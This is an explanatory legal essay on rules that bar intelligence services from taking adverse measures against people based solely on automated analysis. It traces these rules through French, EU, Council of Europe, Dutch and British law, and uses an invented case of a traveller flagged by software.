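# Rules against adverse measures based solely on automated analysis in intelligence law

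## What the rule says and where it came from

Several countries have a sole-basis rule, which forbids their intelligence services to take an adverse measure against a person based only on automated analysis. An adverse measure is an act by a public body that harms a person's legal position or interests, such as refusing a visa, revoking a clearance or making an arrest. Automated analysis is the processing of data by software to produce a result about a person, such as a watch-list match, a score or, with recent AI models, a written assessment. The idea entered French law in 1978, spread from there into European data protection law, and now also appears in the statutes that govern the British and Dutch intelligence services.

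### The traveller case

An invented case shows what the rule has to deal with. An intelligence service runs software over airline bookings, travel histories and telephone records. One evening the software flags a man for attention because he has moved between cities in much the same way as known couriers for an armed group. He is due to land the next morning. An analyst looks at the flag and sends a short report to the border police. In the morning an officer at the airport reads the report and refuses the man entry.

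A sole-basis rule has four elements, and the case contains all of them. The software's result is the automated analysis, and the refusal of entry is the adverse measure. Both are fairly clear here, but small changes to the facts would make them doubtful. If the software had only sorted passengers by arrival time, few lawyers would call its output an analysis of a person. If the police had admitted the man and quietly watched him, it would be harder to say what harm he had suffered.

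The rule applies only to measures based "solely" on automated analysis. If the analyst also had a report from an informant who saw the man hand over cash, the refusal would rest on something besides the software, and the rule would not forbid it. In this case there is no informant, only a flag that a person looked at.

Whether that look is enough depends on the last element, the human who decides. Human intervention is whatever a person does between the automated result and the measure, and how much of it the law requires is disputed. The analyst may have checked the man's bookings, noticed that he works for an airline, and thought hard before writing. Or the analyst may have had two hundred flags to clear before midnight and passed this one on in forty seconds. That would be nominal review, which is approval by a person who does not assess the case. Some laws set a stricter standard, meaningful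 human involvement, under which the person must assess the case and be able to change the outcome. The airport officer complicates the question because the officer also made a decision, but based it on a report that may not have mentioned software.

### Why the service informs and others act

The gap between analyst and officer is normal in intelligence work. A government sets its service's priorities. The service then collects data by intercepting communications, running informants, obtaining records from companies and other agencies, and trading with foreign partners. Software and staff filter, translate and link the material. Analysts compare what is left with what they already know, judge how far to trust it, and write reports for ministers, the armed forces, police and immigration officials. Services can use automated analysis at any of these stages, but they use it mostly between collection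 and the analysts' review, because they gather far more than their people can read.

An intelligence service usually only reports its findings, and other authorities decide whether to act on them. Many democracies have deliberately separated secret intelligence collection from coercive powers, so officers of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, and the AIVD, its Dutch counterpart, cannot arrest anyone. Services also have a practical reason to leave action to others, since a refusal of entry or a prosecution may have to be justified in open proceedings, where they do not want their sources discussed. Security vetting is the main exception, because in some countries the service that investigates a candidate also helps decide whether to grant the clearance.

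This division of labour is awkward for a sole-basis rule, because the service can truthfully claim that it refused nobody entry, and the border police that they ran no software.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The lawmakers who first wrote the rule were worried about computer files on citizens in general, not about such a chain. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) contains the final text of Article 2 of the French data protection law of 6 January 1978. The article bars courts from basing any ruling that involves an assessment of human conduct on automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions of that kind may not have such processing as their *sole* basis ("seul fondement"). An official could therefore use a computer profile alongside other grounds, but a judge could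 not use one at all.

Article 3 added a right for every person to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. Under Article 39, a person who asked what was in a state security file could not see it. A member of the data protection commission would check the file instead, and the applicant would learn only that the check had taken place. Article 2 has no exception for state security, so on its wording the French rule already applied to decisions that officials based on intelligence.

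France largely helped to inspire the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, according to the explanatory statement of a later bill in the Assemblée nationale to transpose it, and Article 15 of the directive supports this claim. The article gave every person a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" of data intended to evaluate "certain personal aspects", such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. The directive thus turned the French prohibition into an individual right. It covered only decisions that produced legal effects for the person or significantly affected them, a threshold absent from the French text, and it added exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorised with safeguards. It also dropped the strict French ban for judges and adopted the weaker of the two French formulas.

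The rule still uses the word "solely", so automated output may be a ground for an adverse measure, even the main ground, as long as it is not the only one. The same article also contained a model for legislatures that wanted to keep profiles out of a class of decisions entirely.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, sets out the rule in Article 22. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ..." if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The processing no longer has to evaluate someone's personality, since profiling is now only an example. The GDPR also added explicit consent to the exceptions. When a decision is allowed because of a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Whether Article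 22 banned such decisions or only gave people a right they had to invoke was disputed until 2023, when the EU's Court of Justice treated it as a prohibition in principle.

France kept its stricter rule for courts throughout. When the Senate adapted the 1978 law to the GDPR, *Amendement n° COM-60* (Joissains, 2018) restated the general rule in the regulation's terms but still barred any court decision founded on profiling. A month later, *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) did much the same for the chapter on police and criminal justice data. Under that amendment, a court may not use an automated evaluation of personality as a basis for assessing someone's behaviour, and other significant decisions may not be based solely on such an evaluation.

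### The police directive and Convention 108+

That French chapter implements the Law Enforcement Directive, which the EU adopted alongside the GDPR in 2016 for police and prosecutors. Article 11 of the directive is closer in tone to the 1978 text. Member states must prohibit a decision based solely on automated processing that has "an adverse legal effect" or significantly affects the person, unless a law authorises it and provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. There is no exception for consent, which makes sense, since a suspect is in no position to give it freely. The word "adverse" means that police need no such authorisation for automated decisions in a person's favour.

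The version of the rule that matters most for intelligence services comes from outside the EU. In 1981 the Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, opened for signature a treaty on automatic data processing, known as Convention 108, which had no rule on automated decisions. In May 2018 the organisation's Committee of Ministers adopted a Protocol to modernise the treaty, and the updated version is known as Convention 108+. As the European Audiovisual Observatory explained, a new Article 9 on the rights of the data subject replaces the old Article 8. Its first paragraph gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them, based solely on automated processing, "without having his or her views taken into consideration".

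Those last words make this a different rule from the EU's. On a literal reading, the border police could refuse the traveller on the flag alone if they had first heard his views and taken them into account. A senator asked Claudia van Bruggen, the Dutch state secretary for justice, whether the Protocol guarantees human intervention or review in far-reaching automated decisions. In *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*, van Bruggen (2026) answered that it does, in line with the GDPR, and pointed to the right in Article 9 and to a companion right to learn the reasoning behind the processing. Her answer passes over the difference from the EU rule. It is also a generous reading, because neither provision mentions a human reviewer, although it is hard to see how an authority could take someone's views seriously without one.

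The Convention also has its own exception to the right, which applies where a law authorises the automated decision and sets out suitable measures to protect the person. Van Bruggen left it to legislatures to decide how to balance the two.

### Why EU law leaves the intelligence services out

The EU has only the powers its member states have given it, and Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union reserves national security to each state as its "sole responsibility". The GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive therefore exclude activities outside the scope of EU law. The AI Act of 2024 more explicitly excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public agency or a private contractor, so its requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems do not apply to the software that flagged the traveller.

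Border police, however, work within the scope of EU law. A single refusal of entry can therefore fall under both national intelligence law, which governs the analyst, and EU law, which governs the officer.

Convention 108+ has no comparable gap. The draft Protocol that went to PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, applied the treaty to all public and private processing within a state's jurisdiction and exempted only personal and household use. It also removed the provisions that let a state declare whole categories of files exempt. States can still restrict particular rights, including those in Article 9, on national security grounds, but only with a law and a justification.

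Britain based its regime directly on this treaty. The Home Office's *Data Protection Act 2018 Factsheet*, issued five days after the Committee of Ministers adopted the Protocol, explains that neither the GDPR nor the police directive suited the intelligence services because national security was outside EU law, whereas the modernised Convention was designed with national security agencies in mind. The resulting regime, Part 4 of the Act, includes a right not to be subject to automated decision-making. An amended test for what counts as such a decision has applied since February 2026. The *Guide to Intelligence Services Processing* from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, still treats Part 4 as separate from the UK's version of the GDPR after Brexit.

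The Netherlands has put its rule in intelligence law itself, in both the Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 (the 2017 Act) and the draft law of 28 August 2026 that would replace it (the 2026 bill). The Dutch government holds that existing law on national security data already meets the modernised Convention, so joining the Convention would not raise the level of protection in the European part of the country. Van Bruggen pointed out that the Convention's principles are minimum standards and that a state may adopt stricter ones.

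The Protocol is not yet in force because it needs 38 ratifications. Moldova's, on 15 May 2026, was the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The monthly lists in the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) show no further ratification in June, September, October or November. The Dutch ratification was still waiting for the Senate's consent in early September, as the government confirmed in the Eerste Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het tweede verslag* (2026). Until the Protocol takes effect, someone in the traveller's position has to rely on whatever the national statute provides.

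### What the rule is for

Legislators and officials have defended the rule on four grounds, which do not all demand the same thing of the analyst.

The most familiar argument for the rule is accuracy. Even good software makes many mistakes when it searches a large crowd for a rare kind of person. In an invented example, 50 of a million travellers are couriers, and the software catches 45 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other travellers. It produces about 1,000 false flags alongside the 45 correct ones. A border force that refused entry to everyone flagged would be wrong more than nineteen times out of twenty. A person who checks each flag can weed out errors if they have information the software lacks, or reason better about the same facts. Otherwise, accuracy is no reason to involve a person.

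Accountability is a separate concern. In 1992 the European Commission, explaining its amended proposal for the directive, warned that software makes results look objective and indisputable, so a human decision-maker may give them too much weight and abdicate responsibility. If the traveller's refusal was a mistake, somebody should have to answer for it, and it isn't enough to say that the system flagged him. Naming a reviewer only partly meets this concern, because a signature shows who approved a decision but reveals little about whether they thought about it.

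The appeal to dignity does not depend on error rates. Article 1 of the 1978 French law required that computing serve every citizen and harm neither human identity nor human rights. The Council of Europe's *Convention 108+ a 25th ratification* (2023) similarly says that the treaty puts the human being back in the "position of subject". On this view, it is wrong to turn a man away because his itinerary resembles other people's, even if the resemblance is a good predictor, since nobody has considered him as an individual. This intuition is powerful, but it demands more than a brief human review, since an analyst who spends forty seconds on a flag has hardly considered him either.

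The last purpose is the chance to be heard, which the Convention addresses most explicitly. The Committee of Ministers endorsed the Protocol's Explanatory Report, in which the Council of Europe notes that the report forms part of the context for interpreting the treaty's terms. Van Bruggen relied on it to explain that, for someone's views to be taken into consideration, they must be able to challenge the decision, dispute errors in the data and question whether the profile is relevant to them. The flagged traveller might simply explain that he flies between those cities because he is cabin crew. But he could do so only if he knew about the flag, and the service will generally not want to tell him.

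## Which analyses and which acts are covered

Whether a human really decided the traveller's case matters only if the rule applies, which depends on what counts as automated analysis and which acts a service may not base on it alone. Dutch law shows the difficulties best, because Dutch governments have tried to legislate on this three times in twenty years, and the latest draft sets quite different boundaries from the current law.

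### From Article 12a to Article 60

The Dutch intelligence act of 2002 regulated almost everything the services did with data, but it was vague about computer analysis. After the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, the government prepared amendments. In the explanatory memorandum, the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2006), ministers admitted that the Act was not explicit enough, especially for outsiders, about methods such as data analysis. They were more concerned with clarity than with any lack of power. Clarity matters because Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life only under a law whose effects people can foresee.

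The ministers intended a new Article 12a to deal with data analysis, in a bill that would also have given the services far more data to analyse. The government could have required banks, credit card companies and airlines to hand over customer records, which would have helped the services map people's finances and movements. It could also have ordered public bodies to give the services online access to their files, so that no official at those bodies would look at each query. The traveller's flag comes from this kind of data. The government withdrew the bill, so Article 12a never became law.

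Article 60 of the 2017 Act allows the AIVD and its military counterpart, the MIVD, to apply automated data analysis to their own files, to open sources and to files that others supply or make accessible. It gives examples of such analysis rather than an abstract definition: the services may compare sets of data automatically, search them using profiles, and compare them to find patterns. Under the sole-basis rule in the third paragraph, the services may not promote or take measures against a person solely on the basis of the results.

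The software that flagged the traveller clearly fits this description, since it combined bookings with telephone records and looked for a courier's pattern of movement. A simple look-up is a less clear case, because an analyst who types one name into one database has used a computer but has hardly compared data sets or applied a profile. The government's memorandum to the 2017 Act, the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2016), discusses the subject under the heading "automated (big) data analysis", and the brackets around "big" leave it unclear whether such small searches count.

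The services and their overseers have not settled how the law on automated analysis applies in practice. A memo of April 2026 on the website of the Eerste Kamer (2026) mentions their continuing disagreement about the use of automated analysis on data from bulk interception, in which a service collects communications from large numbers of people at once. The overseers are the TIB, which reviews requests for intrusive powers in advance, and the CTIVD, which supervises the services' work.

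### What the Dutch law means by measures

In Dutch intelligence law, "measure" has historically had a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech, where it would include a wiretap against the person whose phone is tapped. "Promoting or taking measures" is the name of a specific power. In their 2006 memorandum, the ministers sought to separate it from special powers that serve mainly to gather data, and gave it as the main example of a special power that does not. They also linked their redesign of the power to an evaluation committee's advice on disruption. The 2016 memorandum also discusses automated analysis and measures separately, the former in the chapter on data processing and the latter in a later chapter on other special powers.

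On this reading, a measure is an act that stops or hinders someone. A service might make a courier miss his flight, or persuade a laboratory to move a suspected spy away from its equipment. The verb "promote" matters in the second case because the laboratory moves the suspect. Without that verb, the rule would hardly apply to services that mostly leave action to others.

The Dutch term is therefore narrower than "adverse measure" and does not cover wiretaps. Article 60 would not prevent an analyst from requesting a tap on the traveller's phone based solely on the flag. The minister would have to approve the request, and so would the TIB, since the government promised in the 2016 memorandum that intrusive powers would always need an independent check in advance. Both could refuse because a flag is weak evidence, but they would do so under the general tests of necessity and proportionality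 rather than a rule about automated analysis.

The shared wording and the drafting history both support the narrow reading. A lawyer for the traveller could still argue for a wider one, because Article 60 exists to protect people and having a phone tapped may harm someone more than missing a flight.

### Risk applications in the 2026 bill

By contrast, Article 32 of the 2026 bill, the *Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten*, lets the services automate the execution of the whole act and of the separate act on security screening. The heads of the services must ensure that automation does not affect people or society out of proportion to the interest it serves. Automation is thus a normal way of working that needs no special permission. The definitions in Article 1 do not include automated data analysis.

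The bill applies its extra safeguards to software it calls risk applications. Under Article 33, an application belongs to this class if its results are "not knowable" before use. Taken literally, that would include nearly all software, since people generally use software to get results they don't already have. The drafters presumably meant software whose output a person could not work out from the input and the instructions. A keyword search is predictable in this sense, because a clerk could read the same messages and mark the same ones. A neural network trained on travel records is not, and even its developers could not tell in advance what score a particular passenger would get. A simple formula with fixed weights would also count as predictable, even if its forecasts were poor, so the test can miss software that is dangerous for reasons other than being hard to understand.

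Applications whose use is customary in society are exempt. Without some such exemption, the minister would have to approve spam filters and spelling checkers. But how common a tool is has little to do with how well it performs in intelligence work. A translation program that handles hotel reviews well may mistranslate a joke between two friends as a threat. The exemption also expands without a vote in parliament, because every AI product that becomes ordinary in offices is no longer subject to the general test.

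Article 33(3) classifies two kinds of tool as risk applications, however common they are. The first kind examines biometric characteristics at a distance, as facial recognition does on camera footage. The second identifies people and organisations that qualify for investigation. The government can add others by decree.

Before a service starts using a risk application, it must examine the tool's reliability, give users adequate instructions and obtain the minister's written permission. It must ask the minister to reassess the tool if circumstances require. These precautions concern the tool in general and would not help someone whom an approved tool had wrongly flagged. They also do not apply when a service uses the software only to develop or maintain its own capabilities.

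### Human assessment before a special power

Article 34(4) is the first provision to address individual cases. It requires a human to assess a result from a biometric or target-identification tool before the service requests permission for a special power "solely or partly" because of that result. Special powers are the more intrusive ones, such as tapping a phone.

Article 34(4) requires someone to assess a flag even if an informant's report supports it, so in that respect it is stricter than a sole-basis rule. But once someone has assessed the flag, the service may base its request on the flag alone. The provision also does not cover the other risk applications. For example, a neural network might rank a hundred people already under investigation by how dangerous they seem, and the service might want to tap the phone of the person ranked first. Article 34(4) does not require anyone to assess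 that ranking, because the network does not look for new targets or use biometrics.

The articles also do not specify how thorough the assessment must be. Article 34(4) requires only that a human has "assessed" the results, without saying who that person should be, what information they must have, or whether they must consult anything outside the system. An analyst who spent forty seconds on the traveller's flag could claim to have complied.

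Other provisions might raise the standard somewhat. Article 15 requires the services to carry out the law with proper care, and Article 20 requires data to carry an indication of its reliability or a reference to its source. An analyst who has read instructions on a tool's error rate can at least doubt its output. The services must also record their use of risk applications. The most promising provision is Article 37, which allows the government to make further rules on automation by decree. The government could use such a decree to set a minimum standard for the human assessment, but the bill does not oblige it to.

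Article 35 covers emergencies. If a weighty necessity demands immediate use of a risk application, the service may depart from the requirements of Article 34, provided the minister first agrees, orally if need be. In that case, the service may not request special powers against a natural person solely because of the results. This limit covers all risk applications, not just the two kinds in Article 33(3), but it protects only natural persons. An organisation could therefore be placed under surveillance solely because an untested tool flagged it in an emergency.

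A target-identification tool may ordinarily supply the only ground for a wiretap, provided that a human has assessed its output. After a tool is used in an emergency, the emergency rule requires another ground, but the service may have departed from Article 34, including its requirement of human assessment. The drafters presumably thought that an untested tool should never be enough by itself, which is reasonable. It is less clear why a tested tool should be enough, given how many false flags even good software produces.

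### The partial ban in Article 36

The bill's sole-basis rule is Article 36, headed "Partial ban on full automation". It bars a service from using "automated results" as the sole basis for starting an intelligence investigation into people or organisations, promoting or taking measures against a natural person, or making certain disclosures about someone to others.

The phrase "automated results" has no definition, and the article does not connect it to risk applications. Its natural reading covers the output of any software, including common tools that are exempt from the duties in Article 34. In this respect the new ban is wider than the old one, which applied only to the results of automated data analysis.

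The ban on measures refers to Article 97, which empowers the services to promote or take measures to protect the interests in their care. Article 97 does not define "measures" either, but the cross-reference confirms that the word means a particular power, not every adverse act by a service. The first ban goes well beyond Article 60, because starting an investigation was never a measure in that sense.

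The disclosures in the third paragraph include reports to public prosecutors, urgent reports to bodies with a public task, and personal data given to anyone with the power to act against the person concerned. When a designated body asks the service what it has on someone, the ban applies only if the answer could have adverse consequences. Software alone may therefore report that the files contain nothing on a person, but reporting a match needs more than software. Disclosure often leads to the actual harm, but that problem comes from dividing a decision between several authorities, as in the traveller's case.

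In *Start consultatie nieuwe Wet bescherming nationale veiligheid door de inlichtingen- en veiligheidsdiensten* (Rijksoverheid, 2026), the government promised new safeguards for AI. Hubert's contrasting complaint in *De nieuwe AIVD/MIVD wet* (2026), that the rules on AI had gone, is too sweeping as a description of Articles 33 to 36.

### Six cases

The table shows whether each of the two laws covers three kinds of automated output and three acts by a service. The entries for the acts apply when the service's only ground is an automated result.

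| Case | Article 60 of the 2017 Act | The 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Doubtful for a simple look-up; yes if software compares data sets or applies a profile | An automated result under Article 36, but probably not from a risk application |
| Risk score | Yes, if it comes from comparison, profiles or patterns | An automated result, and usually from a risk application |
| AI-written report | Depends on how the software processed the data | An automated result; the tool may escape the risk-application duties if it is in customary use |
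| Opening a file | No | Yes if this starts an investigation into the person; otherwise no |
| Placing a wiretap | No | No general ban; human assessment for some tools and a ban after emergency use |
| Warning an employer | Yes, if it promotes a measure | Yes, as a measure or a disclosure |

Article 36 rightly makes no exception for simple software such as a keyword search, which may well be less reliable than a neural network. A service might search intercepted messages for the name of a chemical and find a man's message. If an analyst reads the message and finds that he wants to kill weeds, the search has done no more than an index would. If the service opens an investigation because the word occurred, without anyone reading the message, it has relied on an automated result, just as if a neural network had selected him.

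An analyst may have no message or other document to check a risk score against, and then has to reconstruct the reasons for the score or find other evidence. Article 60 covers such a score if the software compared data, used a profile or looked for patterns, as most scoring software does.

An AI-written report falls somewhere between a search hit and a score. Suppose a language model processes four hundred messages and produces a two-page report concluding that the traveller is probably a courier, citing the messages it ranked as the strongest evidence. The analyst can open the cited messages, but not those the model misread and left out. A lawyer could argue that Article 60 covers this analysis because the model compared messages and found a pattern. That argument is weaker if the model only summarised one long letter, although a bad summary can do as much harm.

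Under the bill the report is plainly an automated result, so Article 36 applies. The model may also be a risk application, but this is less certain. Nobody can predict exactly what it will write, which satisfies the general test, but the service could argue that such models are now in customary use. That argument would fail if the service used the model to identify people for investigation, because Article 33(3) has no exemption for common tools. It might succeed if an analyst used the model to write a report on someone who was already a target. The service would then not have to test the model's reliability first, even though a minister might approve a wiretap because of the report.

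Opening a file is hard to classify because Article 36 covers only the start of an intelligence investigation. Article 101 of the bill requires the services to place data that serve their purposes in a file, so a flag may end up in one before anyone has decided to investigate. Elsewhere in the bill, "intelligence investigation" refers to broad subjects, since under Article 7 ministers draw up a four-year list of investigations by theme and priority. If the service is already investigating the armed group, it could argue that adding the traveller to that work starts nothing new. The better reading is that Article 36 concerns investigations into individual people, because it mentions people expressly and would otherwise have very little effect. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding "or extend" after "start".

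The same provision gives some protection against wiretaps. With limited exceptions, the services may use special powers only for intelligence investigations, so if software alone cannot start an investigation, its flag cannot lead directly to a tap on the phone of someone who is not already under investigation. People already under investigation are protected only by the requirement that the service explain in its request why the tap is necessary and proportionate, and why a less intrusive power would not be enough.

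A warning to an employer falls under both laws. If the AIVD tells an airport that a baggage handler is dangerous, hoping that the airport will dismiss him, it promotes a measure. Under the bill, the service would probably also be disclosing personal data to someone who can act against the person, which Article 36 bars when automated results are the only basis. Describing the warning as mere information would not help the service avoid these rules.

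The omission of security clearances is surprising, because losing one is among the most direct harms an intelligence service can cause. The bill expressly allows the services to automate security screening, but its definition of an intelligence investigation does not include screening, and Article 36 does not list the refusal of a clearance. Such a refusal is also hard to classify as a measure under Article 97. General administrative law still applies to screening, although the bill sets it aside for most of the services' other tasks, so a refused candidate can demand reasons and appeal. This gives the candidate an advantage over the traveller, but it does not ensure that anyone considered the case before the refusal.

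These gaps arise because the rule is defined by a list of acts. The GDPR and the modernised Council of Europe convention define theirs by the effect on the person, and losing a clearance would easily count as a significant effect. A secret wiretap probably would too, even though its target feels nothing at the time. A list is easier for an analyst to apply, which matters in secret work because few people outside the service will ever see how it interpreted a vague word like "significantly". But a list gives no protection against harms that the drafters forgot or chose to leave out.

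### Whether opening an investigation harms anyone

The most debatable item on the Dutch list is the start of an investigation. On one view it should not be there, because opening an investigation harms nobody. The traveller can still enter the country and keep his job, and his legal position is unchanged. An investigation is also the normal way to find out whether a flag is right, and a five-minute check of his employment records might clear him. If the service needs other evidence before it may investigate, it may never discover the couriers about whom it has no informant.

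The Dutch data protection authority has taken a comparable position on risk selection by civilian bodies. According to government answers in a Tweede Kamer paper, it advised in October 2024 that automated selection of people falls outside the ban in Article 22 of the GDPR under certain conditions. Among them, the body may use the selection only to judge whether it needs to act, for instance by making enquiries or gathering information, and any consequences for the person must follow only after meaningful human involvement. On this reasoning, a flag that leads an analyst to look more closely is acceptable.

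The reply is that secret surveillance is itself an interference with rights, whatever its consequences. The Dutch government acknowledged in the 2016 memorandum that effective services "by definition" infringe fundamental rights, including privacy, when they use their intrusive powers. The European Court of Human Rights sets an even lower threshold and, as Hubert pointed out in his criticism of the bill, has treated merely holding data about someone's private life as an interference.

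*Leander v. Sweden* (1987) supports this argument only in part. The Swedish police held secret information about a man who wanted to work at a naval museum, and passed it to the navy, which did not give him the job. The court found that storing and releasing the information without letting him refute it had interfered with his private life, but that national security justified the interference. So the argument establishes that an investigation needs a justification, but not that an automated result can never be sufficient.

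That further step depends on what an investigation involves. When a tax office makes enquiries after a risk selection, it often writes to the taxpayer, who can explain the odd figure. An intelligence service may tap a phone, and the person cannot clear up the mistake because he does not know about it. The service may also still hold the data after the suspicion has gone. Under the bill, it can keep personal data collected with special powers until two years after the investigation ends, and an investigation may last more than ten years. This two-year limit does not apply to data in a file, which the service must remove only when they no longer have any meaning for its purposes or turn out to be wrong.

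The threshold for investigating a person supports the same conclusion. The AIVD's main task concerns people who raise a "serious suspicion" that they endanger the democratic order or the state. When most flags are false, as in the example of the million travellers, it is hard to call a single flag a serious suspicion, although it is a good reason to check.

The argument that an investigation harms nobody is therefore persuasive for a short check of records the service already holds, but much less so for anything more. Article 36 could reflect this difference if "starting an investigation" meant beginning to collect new data about the person. An analyst could then look up the traveller's employer based on a flag alone, but would need something more before approaching the traveller's colleagues. The text permits this reading but does not require it. A service could equally treat every look-up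 as preparation and say that the investigation began only when it asked for a wiretap.

### The objection from Jacobs and Jansen

These rules depend on lawyers being able to tell automated analysis from other work with data. In a September 2024 factsheet for the Dutch lower house, Jacobs and Jansen (2024) of Radboud University predicted that the next intelligence law would focus on AI, particularly the automated analysis of bulk data, as the 2017 Act had focused on interception. However, they considered it no longer tenable to keep such analysis as a separate legal category.

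The objection is strong. In 2006 ministers could describe data analysis as a particular method that the law had neglected, although they remarked in the same memorandum that intelligence work is "in its essence data processing". Software is now used in nearly all of that processing. It transcribes a telephone call, translates it, matches the voice to earlier calls and ranks the result on an analyst's screen. If each of these steps is automated data analysis, the category covers almost everything a service does and no longer identifies a particular method. If only complicated steps count, somebody has to decide which steps are complicated, and the answer will change with every new product.

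The 2026 bill partly addresses this. It treats automation as normal and reserves extra duties for tools that seem risky, which is a better use of a minister's attention than approving every comparison of two lists. But it introduces new distinctions, based on whether results are "not knowable" and whether a tool is in "customary" use, that are no easier to maintain than the old one.

The objection affects the ban itself differently. A rule against acting solely on automated results does not need a special category of analysis, and Article 36 has none, but it does need some evidence that is not an automated result. Suppose an informant tells the AIVD in Arabic that the traveller handed over cash, and software transcribes and translates the recording. Most people would say that the evidence is the informant's statement and that the software only translated it. But if the translation is wrong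 and no one who knows Arabic listens to the recording, the analyst is relying on the software's version of what the informant said. The ban would be unworkable if every such translation counted as an automated result, since hardly any evidence would fall outside that category, but if none did, a service could satisfy the rule with a second piece of machine output.

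## What "solely" and "entirely" mean

Whether a sole-basis rule forbids refusing the traveller depends on how much a person must contribute before the decision no longer rests "solely" on automated analysis. There are three main readings.

The any-step reading places a decision outside the rule if a human took any part in it, even just opening the flag and pressing "send". The meaningful-involvement reading counts the human's part only if the person assessed the case and could have changed the outcome, so a decision after nominal review is still solely automated. The determination reading treats a decision as solely automated if the automated result in fact settled the outcome, whatever people did in between. The EU's Court of Justice leaned towards this reading in its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA.

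British law now applies the meaningful-involvement reading to companies, most public bodies and the police. It applies something close to the any-step reading to the intelligence services.

### The wording of 2018

Section 96(1) of the *Data Protection Act 2018* originally barred an intelligence service from taking a decision "significantly affecting" a person if the decision was "based solely on automated processing" of that person's data. Any decision with legal effects counted as significant. The Act had no list of acts like the Dutch one and did not define "solely".

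The police rules used the same phrase, and official descriptions of them favoured the any-step reading. The Home Office (2018) factsheet on law enforcement described automated decision-making as decision-making "that has not involved human intervention". The ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, guidance for police forces that is now under review, explains "solely automated means" as "without human intervention". Taken alone, either phrase would mean that a person's click is enough to stop a decision from being solely automated.

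The charity Privacy International tried to rule this out while the Act was still a Bill. Its *Briefing on the Data Protection Bill for the Committee Stage* (2017) proposed a definition for both the police and the intelligence clauses, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful input by a natural person", but the Act passed without it. The charity relied on draft guidelines in which the EU's data protection authorities warned organisations against "fabricating human involvement". Their example was someone who routinely applies automatic profiles to people "without any actual influence on the result". That example also fits the determination reading, because a reviewer may work hard and still have no influence.

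### Two definitions in the 2025 Act

Parliament finally defined the term in section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. For controllers in general, meaning the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The same test applies to the police. Both must consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision by profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or likely behaviour. The Act does not specify how this factor should count, but presumably a reviewer has to do more when a decision rests mostly on profiling.

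Section 80 replaced "solely on" with "on entirely" for the intelligence services and added a new subsection. Since 5 February 2026, section 96(1) of the *Data Protection Act 2018* has barred significant decisions "based on entirely automated processing". Under section 96(4), a decision fits that description only if the process gives no human being an "opportunity" to "accept, reject or influence the decision".

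Moving the adverb changed what a lawyer has to ask. In the 2018 wording, "solely" described the basis of the decision, so a lawyer would have asked what else the decision rested on, and an informant's report would have been enough to avoid the ban. "Entirely" describes the processing, so the lawyer now has to ask whether a person could intervene in it. A service with no evidence beyond the flag complies if an analyst could have stopped the report. But the ban would cover software that combined the flag with an informant's written statement and sent the report to the border police before anyone could intervene, even though a human source had supplied half the evidence. The new wording is therefore not always narrower, though cases like this must be rare.

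Parliament also attached fairly mild consequences to the demanding definition, which applies to ordinary controllers, and a prohibition to the undemanding one, which applies to the intelligence services. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the general rules as moving from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Companies may now take most significant decisions by software alone if they inform the people affected and let them object, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A ban survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Section 96, which covers the intelligence services, is still a ban, with exceptions that include decisions authorised by law.

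Ministers can also change how the general test applies. With Parliament's approval, they may make regulations declaring that cases they describe do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A Conservative Bill that never became law contained the same power. Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2024) reproduces the Lords debate on that Bill, in which the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones objected that a minister could deem a decision to have had such involvement even if nobody had actively reviewed it. Such regulations could replace the meaningful-involvement reading with the any-step reading, or something weaker, for a whole class of decisions. Section 96 contains no such power, and the services would have little use for one.

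The services' definition can also apply to the police. The 2025 Act allows the Secretary of State to designate joint work by the police and an intelligence service if national security requires it, and Part 4 of the 2018 Act then governs all data processing in that work. The government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025) names Counter Terrorism Policing as a candidate for designation. When its officers work alone, they would need meaningful human involvement in a decision to avoid the rules on automated decisions. In designated work with MI5, an opportunity for that involvement would be enough.

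### The reasons given for the difference

The UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2024) to the Bill give reasons for several other differences between the regimes. According to the notes, the police rules cover only decisions with adverse effects because people are unlikely to see most police decisions about them as positive. The rules omit the exception for contracts because officials could not imagine the police needing it. On section 96, however, the notes only restate the new definition and add that section 97 has been adjusted to match.

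That paragraph is almost identical to one in the UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2023) to the failed Conservative Bill. It still refers to "clause 14", the provision's number in the older Bill, although the provision is clause 80 in the new one. The Labour government seems to have taken over both the definition and its description, and neither set of notes gives a reason for the definition. The June 2025 factsheet has separate entries for automated decisions under the general rules, which it describes as formerly "complex to navigate", and under the police rules, where a new exemption is meant to avoid tipping off suspects. It has no entry for the services' definition.

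Earlier statements, such as the Home Office's point that the EU rules did not suit the intelligence services, address why the services have a separate regime. In another briefing on the 2017 Bill, Privacy International (2017) complained that the security minister had offered no further reasoning. The Home Office's point may justify separate rules, but it does not explain why human involvement must be meaningful in one regime and only possible in the other.

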